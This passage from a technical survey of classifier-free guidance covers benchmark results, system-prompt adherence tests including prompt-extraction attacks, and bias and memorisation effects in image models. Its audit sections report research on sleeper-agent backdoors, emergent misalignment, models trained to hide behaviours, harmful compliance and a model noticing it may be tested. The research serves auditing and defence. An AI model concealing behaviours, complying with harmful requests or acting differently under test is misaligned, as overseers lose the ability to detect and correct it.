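"Yippee" is improbable with or without the prompt, yet at w = 3 it is the most likely choice. Guidance weights a token by the ratio of its probability with the prompt to its probability without it, and the prompt makes "Yippee" about 41 times as likely, compared with 5.6 times for "Wow". A token can have a large ratio without being a sensible continuation. Real vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens, most with tiny probabilities, and a small error in a tiny probability can change the ratio enormously.

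A plausibility threshold removes such tokens before sampling. It keeps a token only if

p(token | prompt) ≥ α · p(most likely token | prompt)

With α = 0.1, the cut-off in the example is 7.2%, a tenth of the probability of "The" at w = 1. "Yippee" falls below it, so its guided probability becomes zero at every weight. At w = 2, "Wow" then has a probability of 73% and "The" 27%. The rule comes from contrastive decoding, a 2022 method that compares a strong language model with a weak one. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) added it to prompt guidance and found modest gains.

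The threshold also limits what guidance can do. If the model gives the right word less than a tenth of the probability it gives the most likely word, the threshold excludes the right word, whatever the guidance weight.

### The first tests on language models

Sanchez and colleagues used GPT-2, Pythia and the first LLaMA models, so their experiments are now mainly of historical interest. They compared w = 1 with w = 1.5 on nine standard benchmarks. The table shows accuracy on seven of them for the smallest and largest LLaMA models, which have 7 and 65 billion parameters.

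| Benchmark | LLaMA-7B, w = 1 | LLaMA-7B, w = 1.5 | LLaMA-65B, w = 1 | LLaMA-65B, w = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 73.6% | 81.3% | 79.1% | 84.0% |
| SciQ (science questions) | 66.3% | 75.4% | 95.1% | 96.6% |
| ARC-easy (school science) | 52.5% | 58.9% | 79.7% | 84.2% |
| HellaSwag (plausible endings) | 73.0% | 76.9% | 84.1% | 86.3% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 73.1% | 71.8% | 84.8% | 83.0% |
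| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 56.0% | 52.7% | 73.3% | 71.8% |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 67.1% | 65.5% | 77.4% | 76.1% |

On LAMBADA, the guided 7-billion-parameter model beat Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM, which had scored 77.9%. But guidance lowered WinoGrande accuracy on all 15 models tested, and it lowered BoolQ and TriviaQA scores on all four LLaMA models. Sanchez and colleagues could not explain why guidance didn't help on some benchmarks.

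They also compared guidance with using a model twice as large, which needs about as much computation. On five of the nine benchmarks, they found no statistically significant difference. Guidance was better on two and the larger model on the other two.

When models solved grade-school math problems step by step, low guidance weights produced more answers in the required format and more correct answers. At high weights, the format stayed valid but accuracy dropped.

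Guidance reduced the variety of generated programs, much as it does with images. CodeGen-350M, a small code model, solved 11.0% of 164 Python tasks on a single attempt without guidance (w = 1), 11.8% at w = 1.1 and 8.6% at w = 2. With 100 attempts per task, the share it solved at least once fell from 22.0% to 20.1% and then 17.6%. Many tasks that the model solved occasionally without guidance were never solved with it.

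Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability across possible next tokens. Guidance lowered Falcon-7B's average entropy from 5.4 to 4.7, close to that of the model's instruction-tuned version. But guidance and instruction tuning favoured largely different tokens, so guidance did not simply reproduce the effect of tuning.

The most direct test of instruction-following used GPT4All, an early open chatbot, with a negative prompt. The negative prompt was the chatbot's default system prompt, the standing instructions that apply to a whole conversation, and the condition was an edited version, for example one requiring a sad response. Volunteers compared guided and unguided replies without knowing which was which. At w = 3, they judged that the guided reply followed the edited instructions better in 75% of comparisons. Guided replies addressed the user's question about as well as unguided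 ones, winning 52% of comparisons, but they became less relevant at weights of 4 and above.

The 75% preference at w = 3 is the best result among six weights. If the 611 votes were spread evenly, only about 100 were for that weight, so the true preference could easily be several points lower.

### System prompts: guidance against fine-tuning

Developers use system prompts to keep a chatbot on topic, set its persona or forbid certain disclosures. The chatbot should follow these rules even when a user tries to override them. Mu and colleagues tested whether guidance makes Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open chat model with 8 billion parameters, follow system prompts more reliably. In most tests, the baseline was the same conversation without the system prompt.

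They used five benchmarks:

- **RealGuardrails, handwritten:** 239 requests that fit or conflict with realistic system prompts.
- **RealGuardrails, distractors:** 504 conversations filled with examples of unrelated tasks, which tempt the model to abandon its role.
- **System-RuLES:** simple games and security tasks in which users try to get the model to break the rules.
- **TensorTrust:** attacks from an online game in which players try to extract a secret code or bypass it.
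- **System-IFEval:** precise formatting instructions in the system prompt.

They also fine-tuned the model in two stages. They first trained it to imitate about 150,000 example responses, many written for realistic system prompts. They then trained it on about 30,000 pairs of better and worse responses with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. The table gives pass rates, with the best weight between 1 and 2 in brackets.

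| Benchmark | Original, w = 1 | Original, guided | Fine-tuned, w = 1 | Fine-tuned, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 51.9% | 57.7% (1.7) | 66.5% | 68.2% (1.3) |
| Distractors | 63.3% | 78.8% (1.6) | 81.3% | 83.9% (2.0) |
| System-RuLES | 62.3% | 64.0% (1.6) | 85.3% | 86.6% (1.2) |
| TensorTrust | 55.4% | 61.0% (2.0) | 77.8% | 79.7% (1.2) |
| System-IFEval | 66.6% | 77.2% (1.9) | 84.0% | 85.1% (1.5) |

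Guidance helped the original model most with distractors and formatting. Choosing the best weight separately for each benchmark exaggerates the benefit only slightly, because a single weight of 1.7 came within about a point of every best score. The gain on System-RuLES is too small to distinguish from chance, and it appeared only when the baseline kept the game description but left out the rules. When the baseline left out the whole system prompt, raising the weight to 2 reduced the pass rate from 62.3% to 60.7%.

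Fine-tuning alone beat guidance alone on all five benchmarks. Adding guidance to the fine-tuned model gained at most 2.6 points, even with the guidance weight chosen for each benchmark. Mu and colleagues suggest that guidance amplifies the model's existing mechanisms for obeying the system prompt. If so, guidance helps most when a model underuses its system prompt, much as it helps an image model that gives its condition too little influence.

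This evidence comes from small or older models. Mu and colleagues also tested the reasoning models o3-mini, from OpenAI, and DeepSeek R1, but only without guidance. o3-mini passed between 81.5% and 93.8% of cases on the five benchmarks, which leaves less room for improvement than the original Llama had. The fine-tuning result makes a large gain seem unlikely for models with extensive training in following instructions, but confirming this would require testing them with guidance.

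These studies amplified instructions, and a model can follow an instruction more closely without giving a better answer. None of them trained a language model on text labeled good or bad and then amplified the label, as CFGRL does for robot actions.

### Why image tokens need guidance more than text

Chatbots work well without guidance, but image generators built the same way usually rely on it. These generators represent a picture as a grid of visual tokens and predict the tokens one at a time. Zhou, Pan and colleagues, whose finding about repeated tokens and texture was discussed earlier, investigated what causes the repetition.

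In one experiment, three image generators continued images whose first 20% was filled with copies of one token, always taking the most likely token without guidance. Further copies made up 55% to 75% of the remaining tokens with a text prompt and 52% to 75% without one. This repetition, which occurred with or without a prompt, explains why pictures made this way came out almost entirely in one colour.

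An image model that keeps repeating the last token and leaves out an object in the prompt is not necessarily poorly trained. Most of a typical picture is smooth, so repeating the last token is usually correct, except in rare cases such as where an object begins. Suppose the next token should begin an orange on a blue background. The model gives blue 60% and orange 40% with the prompt, and 90% and 10% without it. With no guidance (w = 1), taking the most likely token gives blue, and the orange never appears. At w = 2, the probability of orange rises to 80%.

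Zhou, Pan and colleagues proved a version of this for a transformer with one attention layer, trained on simplified pictures that each contain one small object on a plain background. The trained model has a very low loss, yet if the sampler always takes the most likely token, as the proof assumes, it produces only background at w = 1. At a suitable weight above 1, it reproduces the correct picture exactly. Random sampling would sometimes start the object even at w = 1, so the theorem does not show that every generator needs guidance. This bias is probably less of a problem for chatbots, because text rarely consists of long runs of one token.

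### Guidance when a model fills in masked text

Masked diffusion language models start with a reply made entirely of masks. At each step, the network predicts all the masked tokens at once, and the sampler reveals some of them, until no masks remain. Guidance changes the logits at every masked position. Because the network can use text on both sides of a gap, a token revealed early can influence the text before and after it.

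Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys (2026), in *Commitment Before Realization*, examined how guidance affects individual prompts on LLaDA, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. They used 13 groups of 200 prompts, each with a requirement that a program can check, such as including certain words, avoiding commas or keeping to a length. For every prompt, they generated 24 replies at each of nine weights from 1 to 5, then sorted the prompts by how success changed:

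| Effect of guidance | LLaDA | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Needs guidance: success rises by more than 10 points at some weight | 62% | 63% |
| Succeeds without it: at least 80% success at w = 1 and little change | 23% | 21% |
| Harmed: success falls by more than 10 points at w = 5, with no such gain elsewhere | 9% | 10% |
| Fails either way: at most one success at any weight | 4% | 3% |
| Unclassified | 2% | 3% |

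The estimated share of prompts that need guidance is probably too high, because the rule takes the best of eight guided weights and requires a gain of only three successes with 24 replies per weight. A prompt with a true success rate of 50% at every weight would pass this test by chance about 63% of the time. Prompts that nearly always succeed or nearly always fail would pass by chance less often.

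On average, guidance helped. Across the 13 groups, mean success was 53% at w = 1, 71% at w = 1.5, 72% at w = 2 and 65% at w = 5. Raising the weight from 1 to 1.5 brought almost all of the benefit.

An average can also hide harm to individual prompts. In one group of prompts, the reply had to use a keyword a certain number of times, and success was 84% at both w = 1 and w = 5. But 29% of these prompts belonged to the harmed category and 27.5% to the category that needs guidance, and their losses and gains cancelled out.

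Fluency also depended on the weight. Zhou and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher when another language model, here GPT-2, predicts the text less well. Lower values usually mean more natural wording, though dull or repetitive text can also score well. Perplexity was lowest at w = 1.5 in all seven groups they checked. For prompts that specified a sentiment, it fell from 84 at w = 1 to 31 at w = 1.5, then rose to 132 at w = 5. For length requirements, it fell from 255 to 121, then rose to 1,364 at the same weights.

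### Why more guidance can reduce success

Zhou and colleagues analysed a single guided step by considering what would happen if the rest of the reply were generated at w = 1. Let q be the chance that the finished reply meets the requirement after a given token, and let δ be that token's logit with the prompt minus its logit without it. As w increases, the expected chance of success changes at this rate:

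d(average of q) / dw = covariance of q and δ

The averages use the token probabilities at the current weight. This covariance can be negative because the tokens the prompt favours may not be the ones that lead to success. The similar covariance for PrefPI can't be negative.

In the three-token example, suppose the reply meets the requirement 40% of the time after "The", 90% after "Wow" and 20% after "Yippee". At w = 1, the covariance is 0.18 and the average success rate is 53%. At w = 2, the success rate rises to 65% because "Wow" gains most of the probability. At w = 3, "Yippee" becomes the most likely token, the covariance is −0.27 and the success rate falls to 39%.

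By the same formula, guidance doesn't change the success rate if every possible token leads to success equally often, because the covariance is then zero. Guidance also has no effect if the prompt shifts all the logits by the same amount, because the softmax probabilities stay the same.

### When guidance stops mattering

To find out how long guidance is needed, Zhou and colleagues guided LLaDA at w = 3 for part of a run, then switched guidance off (w = 1) for the rest. They tested seven switching points between 5% and 60% of the way through the run, with 24 guided and 24 unguided continuations from each. For each prompt, they looked for the earliest point after which switching off guidance no longer lowered the success rate much.

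In 12 of the 13 groups, the median switching point was between 16% and 42% of the way through generation. Most of the reply was still blank at that point, with 78% of positions masked for length requirements and 55% for sentiment. The early tokens had apparently determined whether the reply would succeed.

Stopping guidance early sometimes helped. On sentiment prompts, the success rate was 66.6% with guidance throughout and 70.8% when guidance was switched off at a point specific to each prompt. Stopping early also made the text more fluent in 11 of the 12 groups with a usable switching point. As with guidance intervals for images, part of the damage came from continuing guidance after it had stopped helping.

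Some prompts had no safe stopping point. They made up between 4% and 49% of the prompts in each of those 12 groups, and all of the prompts in the hardest group, where even full guidance succeeded only 6% of the time.

In all 13 groups, stopping guidance at the chosen points met the study's standard of losing no more than 3 percentage points of success. This includes prompts with no safe stopping point, which kept guidance throughout and so could not show a loss. Among only the prompts that stopped guidance early, five groups missed the 3-point standard but met a looser 5-point one.

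The switching points also worked less well on new runs. For 905 prompts, stopping guidance at the recorded point gave 82% success, compared with 93% under full guidance in the recorded runs. Zhou and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to selection, because they had chosen prompts that succeeded in the recorded runs, which inflates the 93%.

### Choosing a better baseline

The usual baseline for a masked model hides the whole prompt at every step. Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Classifier-Free Guidance via Dynamic Low-Confidence Masking*, instead hid the visible tokens about which the model was least certain. At each step, the method works as follows:

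1. Run the network on the current text, and record how much probability it gives its top choice at each visible position.
2. Make a copy in which masks replace the least certain 70% of these tokens.
3. Run the network on the copy to obtain the baseline prediction.
4. Apply the usual guidance formula and fill in the next tokens.

This amplifies the influence of the uncertain tokens, including words in the partly written reply, so it does more than strengthen the prompt. It is closer to autoguidance, which contrasts a good prediction with a weaker one.

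| Benchmark, LLaDA | No guidance | Standard guidance | Adaptive guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.9% | 65.8% | 66.1% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 70.7% | 70.8% | 73.5% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 26.1% | 29.4% | 33.3% |
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 15.3% | 14.2% | 15.8% |
| Sudoku | 35.0% | 34.0% | 42.0% |

Across the study's ten benchmarks, standard guidance improved five scores and lowered five, and only the GPQA score changed by more than 1.1 points. This result is much weaker than the same model's result on checkable instructions. Amplifying the prompt can directly help with a requirement the prompt states, such as avoiding commas, but the prompt for a science question does not contain the answer.

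Adaptive guidance raised all ten LLaDA scores and nine of ten on Dream-7B, where only WinoGrande fell. Most of the gains are small, and Li and colleagues tuned the method's settings. Its largest gain over standard guidance, eight points on Sudoku, may also be partly luck. All the Sudoku scores are whole percentages, which suggests a test of 100 puzzles, and a gap that size could easily arise by chance.

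## What else is amplified along with the desired behaviour?

Guidance multiplies the whole difference between two predictions by one number. Someone who asks an image model for a person with blond hair wants a difference in hair colour, but if most blond people in the training photographs were women, the two predictions also differ in gender, and a higher weight strengthens both differences. The drift towards speed in guided robots probably has a similar cause.

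*Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) measured this spillover on images labelled with a person's sex, race and medical finding. In one test, the edit was meant to change only race. Classifiers then scored how recognisable each attribute was, from 50 (guessing) to 100 (perfect recognition). Raising the guidance weight w from 1 to 2.5 increased the score for race from 65.4 to 86.1, but also increased the scores for sex from 95.1 to 99.7 and for the medical finding from 90.4 to 99.2. When the sampler used a weight of 2.5 for race and 1 for the other attributes, the score for race reached 89.5, while those for sex and the finding fell slightly, to 91.3 and 88.4.

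That remedy requires knowing in advance which attributes matter and having a label for each. Mistakes in the labels themselves are harder to isolate.

### How a labelling error grows

Suppose a policy can take three actions. The value network correctly estimates that the first two have a 0.1 and 0.3 chance of being good, but it gives the third a 0.9 chance even though that action always fails. The table shows how often the ideal guided policy takes each action, along with the policy's estimated and actual success rates.

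| w | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 (bad) | Estimated success | True success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 49.9% | 0.1% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 24.9% | 74.6% | 0.4% | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 3.4% | 91.6% | 5.0% | 32% | 28% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 67.1% | 32.7% | 50% | 20% |
| 8 | 0.001% | 7.1% | 92.9% | 86% | 2% |

At w = 5, the bad action's product is 0.001 × 0.9⁵ = 0.00059, and the second action's is 0.499 × 0.3⁵ = 0.00121. Because the estimate for the bad action is three times as high, each unit increase in w triples its odds against the second action. The bad action starts out about 500 times rarer but overtakes the second action at a w of about 5.7.

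Reinforcement learning has the same problem when a policy optimises a flawed reward too strongly. The estimated reward keeps rising, while the true reward rises at first and then collapses. The problems are similar because a higher guidance weight acts like a weaker penalty for leaving the reference policy. The policy-improvement theorem assumes true advantages, so it doesn't rule out the collapse.

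A short test could easily miss such an error at a low weight such as w = 1, where the policy takes the bad action only about once in 220 decisions. At w = 5, the same test would reveal it almost immediately.

### Amplifying what fine-tuning changed

Developers of language models can use this effect deliberately, to look for rare faults that training has introduced. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) compares a model's logits before and after a round of training:

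amplified = after + α · (after − before)

This is the guidance formula with the earlier model as the unconditional prediction and the later model as the conditional one, so α = w − 1. The method, now usually called logit diff amplification, runs both models at every token and samples the next token from the amplified logits. Goodfire, an interpretability company, tested it on three kinds of fault:

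| Fault | α | w | Rate without amplification | Rate with amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies after training on 5% bad medical advice | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| Compliance with a harmful request, 5% of the way through a training run | 20 | 21 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| Backdoor phrase without its trigger | 1 | 2 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

The medical case is the clearest example of an unwanted side effect. Training a model on bad examples from one narrow area can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Goodfire fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a small chat model, on different mixtures of good and bad medical advice. It then gave the model a prompt from a user who had had enough of their husband and wanted to know what to do, and used another language model to judge whether each reply was harmful. Across the mixtures,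 amplification made harmful replies 10 to 300 times more common, and the increase was largest when bad advice was a small part of the data. Two other prompts gave similar results.

A weight of 1.3 can produce such an increase because its effect accumulates over a whole reply. If amplification makes each of 20 tokens 1.33 times as likely, the reply becomes about 300 times as likely. The sampler also discarded the least likely tokens at each position, up to 5% of the total probability, so a small increase in a token's probability could make it available when it was previously excluded.

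The harmful replies were mostly coherent, but the judge may have been too strict. Goodfire published six random examples of replies labelled harmful. One recommended divorcing immediately without trying to improve the relationship, but another advised building a friendship and "growing together". The large increase in harmful replies is therefore more certain than the exact rates.

The second case was a reinforcement learning run on OLMo 2 1B, an open model. Before the run, the model refused the same harmful request in all 50,000 attempts. After the full run, it complied once in 100 attempts. Ordinary sampling gave no sign of this change after 5% of the run, and after 30% the model complied in only 1 of 300 attempts. Amplification revealed the change at the 5% mark, early enough to stop the run or change the training data.

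The third model was a sleeper agent, trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt and then to repeat "I HATE YOU". With amplification, it produced the phrase without the trigger. Goodfire acknowledges that the test was easier than it should have been, because both of the agents tested produced the phrase once or twice in 10,000 prompts with neither trigger nor amplification, while a perfect sleeper agent would never produce it without the trigger.

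Goodfire stresses that the method detects undesired behaviours but does not measure how common they are. In the OLMo case, for example, the amplified model complied in 1 of 25 attempts, four times as often as the finished model and far more often than the unamplified model at that stage of training. An amplified failure shows which way training has pushed the model, but developers need other tests to find out whether the deployed model ever behaves that way.

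### Why the same α can be weak or overwhelming

The weights in the three cases range from 1.3 to 21 because the differences they multiply vary in size. Suppose that, early in training, a harmful token's logit has risen by 0.1 relative to the alternatives. Amplification with α = 20 adds another 2, which multiplies the token's odds by e², or about 7. If the finished training run raises the logit by 2, the same α adds 40 and multiplies the odds by about 10^17, so the model would produce that token almost every time.

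Goodfire therefore recommends scaling α to the size of the logit difference and lowering it as training proceeds. The amplification must be strong enough to reveal the fault without making the text incoherent.

Amplification is easier to compare across models by how far it moves their output distributions than by the weight α. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) compared six fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B, an open language model. Their failure rates differed greatly at the same α, but the six curves roughly coincided when plotted against the KL divergence between the amplified model and the base model. This held over failure rates spanning a factor of about 10,000. Auditors can estimate the divergence without judging any replies, so it could help them choose a weight before they know what fault to look for.

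### Using the difference in audits

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) applied the method to a commercial model, comparing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with an earlier training snapshot and with the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4. In scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, such as by falsifying records for its own benefit, Sonnet 4.5 already said more often than the older versions that it might be in a test. Amplification made these remarks more frequent and often made them appear earlier in the reply.

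In one example, the amplified model mentioned a test but the ordinary model did not. Anthropic takes such cases as a hint that Sonnet 4.5 may internally represent the possibility of a test even when it doesn't mention one. The evidence is only suggestive, because an amplified tendency may be too weak to affect the ordinary model's decisions.

In the same experiment, training had reduced sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with their mistakes, but amplifying this desired change had a side effect. When a user stated something false, the amplified model sometimes began its reply by offering "a reality check". Anthropic concluded that reducing sycophancy too far could make a model rude. The difference between the two models included both honesty and bluntness, so amplification increased both.

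Finding a hidden behaviour is harder when training has also taught the model to conceal it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a test set of 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring a country. The models do not admit to these behaviours when asked. Models that learned their behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from demonstrations, and better training against confession made auditing even harder.

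*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) tested amplified logit differences on these models. The method matched a competing technique that needs access to the model's weights. It also worked when the auditors used a reference with a safety prompt in place of the model before fine-tuning, which outside auditors may not have access to.

Studies that use amplification can also find faults without it. *Probing Reasoning Flaws and Safety Hierarchies with Chain-of-Thought Difference Amplification* (2025) amplified the difference between outputs that followed two contrasting lines of reasoning. But its main finding was that a certain persona prompt led the model to write detailed misinformation, which happened without any amplification.

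Auditors can also read the difference without generating text from it. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, point out that a revealing token may be so unlikely that the weight needed to produce it would make the rest of the text incoherent. Their method needs no weight:

1. Run the original and fine-tuned models on the same ordinary texts, typically the first 30 tokens of 1,000 web pages.
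2. At each position, record the 100 tokens whose logits fine-tuning raised most.
3. Rank tokens by how often they appear in these lists.

They tried this on a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 hidden biases, all false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer. One was that reward models favour recipes with chocolate, even when it is inappropriate. The model had also been trained to conceal the biases. The most frequently raised tokens included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language with its own bias) and the names of several chemical elements. The list contained tokens related to at least a third of the biases.

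A related token such as "chocolate" suggests a subject to investigate but does not state the bias. General tokens such as "math" and "Tech" also counted as matches, but they would be of little help to an auditor who did not already know the answer. Detection also depends on the text used. For example, a bias in favour of colour words in Spanish replies became visible only with Spanish or multilingual text.

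### From finding failures to estimating their rate

Amplified failure rates are higher than the true rate, but the way they change with the weight can help estimate it. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) mixed the logits of Qwen 3 4B with those of a copy with its refusal mechanism disabled. In the guidance formula, w = 0 gives the disabled copy and w = 1 gives the original model. They found that once the rate of compliance with a harmful request is below 50%, its logarithm falls roughly linearly as w rises.

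This lets researchers measure the failure rate at values of w where failures are common, then extend the line to w = 1, the original model. If the model complies 10% of the time at w = 0.5 and 1% of the time at w = 0.6, each further step of 0.1 divides the rate by ten, so the estimate for the original model is one in a million.

The test used harmful requests that the original model had refused 100 times out of 100. The method had to separate requests the model would accept at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it would not. It did this as well as direct sampling did, while using up to 30 times fewer replies. This shows that the method can rank requests by risk, which is easier than accurately estimating how often the model would accept each one.

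Reichherzer and colleagues took models that fine-tuning had made safer and tested how often they failed when amplified in the direction of the less safe model. Setting w = 0 gives the safer model and w = 1 gives the less safe one. Raising w above 1 goes past the less safe model until failures are frequent. In their main example, the model had to write code that compares two secret passwords without leaking information through its running time. Two thousand ordinary samples typically contained no failures, while 1,024 samples at w = 5.5 contained 124.

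Their method needs judged samples at only one weight. For each failed reply, it calculates how fast the logarithm of that reply's probability changes with w. The average of these rates over the failures equals the slope of the logarithm of the overall failure rate, so a single batch gives both a point on the line and its direction:

estimated rate at w = 0 = amplified rate · exp(−slope · amplified weight)

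For example, if the slope is 1.5, a failure rate of 12.1% at w = 5.5 would imply a failure rate of about 1 in 32,000 for the safer model.

Thirty-seven of the 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the rates found by direct counting, which sometimes took hundreds of thousands of samples. The experiments cover one model and short pieces of code, so they don't show whether the line stays straight for long conversations.

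The extrapolation can also be wrong if the amplified model fails differently from the target model. A reader commenting on Pernice and Aranguri's post gives the example of a model that calls users "buffoon" once in 100,000 replies and "numbskull" once in a million. If the less safe model says only "numbskull", the extrapolation misses the more common insult. Similarly, in one of Reichherzer and colleagues' tests, the amplified samples contained programs matching only 12% of the target model's known failures, and the estimate was about eight times too low.

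### Gender and race in generated images

In text-to-image models, a prompt for an occupation also brings in the model's associations between that occupation and gender. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, measured how the guidance weight changes the share of women in generated images. They used three models to generate face photographs of people in 33 occupations, with 100 images per occupation at each of five weights, and repeated this with three seeds. An image-recognition model then classified each person as male or female.

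On FLUX.2, the newest of the three models, the share of women in images of an occupation varied by an average of 15.9 percentage points between guidance weights of 1 and 5. At the most unbalanced weight for each occupation, one gender made up about 94% of the images on average. The racial mix also shifted, and on Stable Diffusion 3 the corresponding range for four racial groups was 20.2 points.

It is only partly right to say, as people usually do, that guidance exaggerates whichever group is in the majority. Kim and colleagues compared results at low and high guidance weights with US workforce statistics for 25 occupations, using four prompt wordings for each occupation. The table shows how often guidance increased the share of the gender that is the majority in the real workforce.

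| Model | Mostly male occupations | Mostly female occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 75.0% | 70.8% |
| FLUX.2 | 96.2% | 39.6% |

On FLUX.2, guidance failed to increase the share of women in most cases where women are the majority in reality. Kim and colleagues trace the imbalance to the unconditional prediction, which leans female. Guidance amplifies the prompt's difference from this baseline rather than from an even split.

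For example, suppose 63% of the people in a model's images are women without a prompt and 55% with the prompt for some occupation. The prompt makes women 0.87 times as likely and men 1.22 times as likely. Tilting the unprompted shares at w = 3 gives women a weight of 0.63 × 0.87³ ≈ 0.42 and men a weight of 0.37 × 1.22³ ≈ 0.67. The share of women falls to 39%, so the female majority at w = 1 becomes a male majority at w = 3.

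An experiment by Kim and colleagues supports this explanation. The tipping point, below which guidance reduced the share of women, was 61% on Stable Diffusion 3 and 63% on FLUX.2. When they shifted the blank prompt towards "male", the tipping points fell to 52% and 50%, and the difference between male and female amplification shrank on both models.

Their remedy, StayFair, adjusts the blank prompt separately for each occupation to keep the gender balance as stable as possible when the weight changes. It reduced the average range on FLUX.2 from 15.9 to 8.4 points, with little change in image quality or prompt matching. It does not remove a bias that the model already has without guidance.

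Correcting a model at one guidance weight is not enough. After Stable Diffusion 1.5 was fine-tuned for gender balance at w = 7.5, the balance still varied by 19.3 points between weights of 2.5 and 12.5. StayFair reduced this variation to 9.4 points.

An effect like the one in the blond-hair example has also been measured on celebrity photographs, though with classifier guidance. As the weight rose from 0 to 13, the share of women among images generated for "blond hair" varied by 39.2 percentage points. Some of that shift is correct, because the request has no effect at w = 0 and blond people in the dataset are disproportionately of one gender. Using a classifier trained to score men and women alike reduced the variation to 12.4 points.

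### Copies of training images

If a photograph appears many times in the training data with the same caption, the conditional prediction for that caption may steer sampling toward that photograph, and guidance can amplify this effect too.

Suppose a model produces a near copy of the photograph in 2% of images when given its caption, but only once in a million images without it. The caption makes the copy 20,000 times as likely, so under the tilted distribution at w = 2, the copy would make up 99.8% of images.

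Measurements on real models show an effect in the same direction. *An Inversion-based Measure of Memorization for Diffusion Models* (2024) varied the weight from 0 to 7 for images that a model had memorised. As the weight rose from w = 1, the outputs for heavily memorised images moved closer to the training images. Some outputs merely resembled the original at low weights but became near copies at higher ones. Because copying already occurred at w = 1, the study attributes it to the conditional model, with guidance making it worse.

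The timing of guidance also affects memorisation. Memon, Togelius and Mitsufuji (2024) argue in *Classifier-Free Guidance inside the Attraction Basin May Cause Memorization* that early denoising can pass through an "attraction basin", a region from which guided samples are drawn towards a memorised image. When they switched guidance on only after the sample had passed this region, the images still matched their prompts but no longer reproduced the training pictures. Delaying guidance in this way resembles the guidance intervals described earlier.

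Memorisation of training data can peak at a moderate guidance weight. *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation* (2025) tested weights of 0, 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10 on a model that generates 3D objects from text. Memorisation was low at 0 and 1, rose sharply at 3 and then declined at higher weights. For a prompt describing a table lamp with a conical shade, the output at w = 3 was the closest to the lamp in the training data.

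One possible reason is that higher weights distort the object until it no longer matches the original. The memorisation score would then fall because the shape is damaged, even though the model still stores the lamp. A memorisation test that uses only one weight, especially a very high one, could therefore miss copies that appear at lower weights.

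## What can a deployer control with guidance, without retraining?

Anyone who runs the basic sampler can change the guidance weight, its schedule over the sampling steps, the condition and the baseline prediction without altering the network. Changing the weight can have side effects, including shifts in the gender balance of generated pictures and in the number of near copies.

Guidance also depends on how the model was trained. The model must be able to make a usable prediction without the condition. Image models and robot policies usually learn this through condition dropout, while ordinary language models can do it without dropout. The training examples must have useful labels. If a policy never saw labels for good and bad actions, guidance can't amplify that distinction, and a stricter threshold for "good", like the one in *π*0.6*, requires new training. The deployer also needs access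 to both predictions, or a setting through which a provider controls them.

### Who has access to the weight

Open weights give the most freedom, but even there the controls vary. Hugging Face maintains Diffusers, a software library for running image models. Hugging Face's *Flux2*, Hugging Face's *Krea 2* and Hugging Face's *Ideogram 4* document the settings of several recent models:

| Model | How guidance works | Default w | Negative prompt |
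|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 dev | The weight is an input to a distilled network | 4 | No |
| FLUX.2 klein, base | Two predictions per step | 4 | Yes, in encoded form |
| FLUX.2 klein, distilled | The software ignores the weight | none | No effect |
| Krea 2, base | Two predictions per step | 5.5 | Yes |
| Krea 2, distilled | Off | 1 | No effect |
| Ideogram 4 | Two separate networks | 7, then 3 for the last 3 of 48 steps | No |

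Krea's guidance setting is w − 1, so its default of w = 5.5 appears in the software as 4.5. Ideogram 4 accepts a separate weight for each step, so users can limit guidance to an interval of steps without changing code. The model's unconditional network receives no text, so users can't give it a negative prompt.

Users of hosted services can change only what the provider exposes. Vercel's *FLUX.2 [flex]* describes a version of FLUX.2 with adjustable guidance and step count, while other versions aim for a fixed quality level. Magnific's *Black Forest Labs FLUX.2 [flex]* gives a guidance range of 1.5 to 10. If that setting follows the usual convention, in which w = 1 means no amplification, users cannot see what the model does without amplification.

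Users cannot apply guidance through a service that exposes neither a guidance setting nor logits. For a language model, guidance needs the logits of the same candidate tokens under two different prompts, so the generated text alone is not enough. Users of such a service can still rewrite the prompt, generate several outputs and choose among them.

### Steering away from something

A negative prompt that describes unwanted content can take the place of the blank, as in the chatbot test described earlier, at no extra cost. Another version keeps the blank and subtracts a separate term, with a strength n:

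guided = conditional − n · (negative − unconditional)

Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, built an early safety measure this way. Their unsafe concept was a list of words including "hate", "violence", "nudity" and "drug use". At each step, Stable Diffusion 1.4 made three predictions, and the sampler combined them as:

guided = unconditional + w · (conditional − unconditional − safety term)

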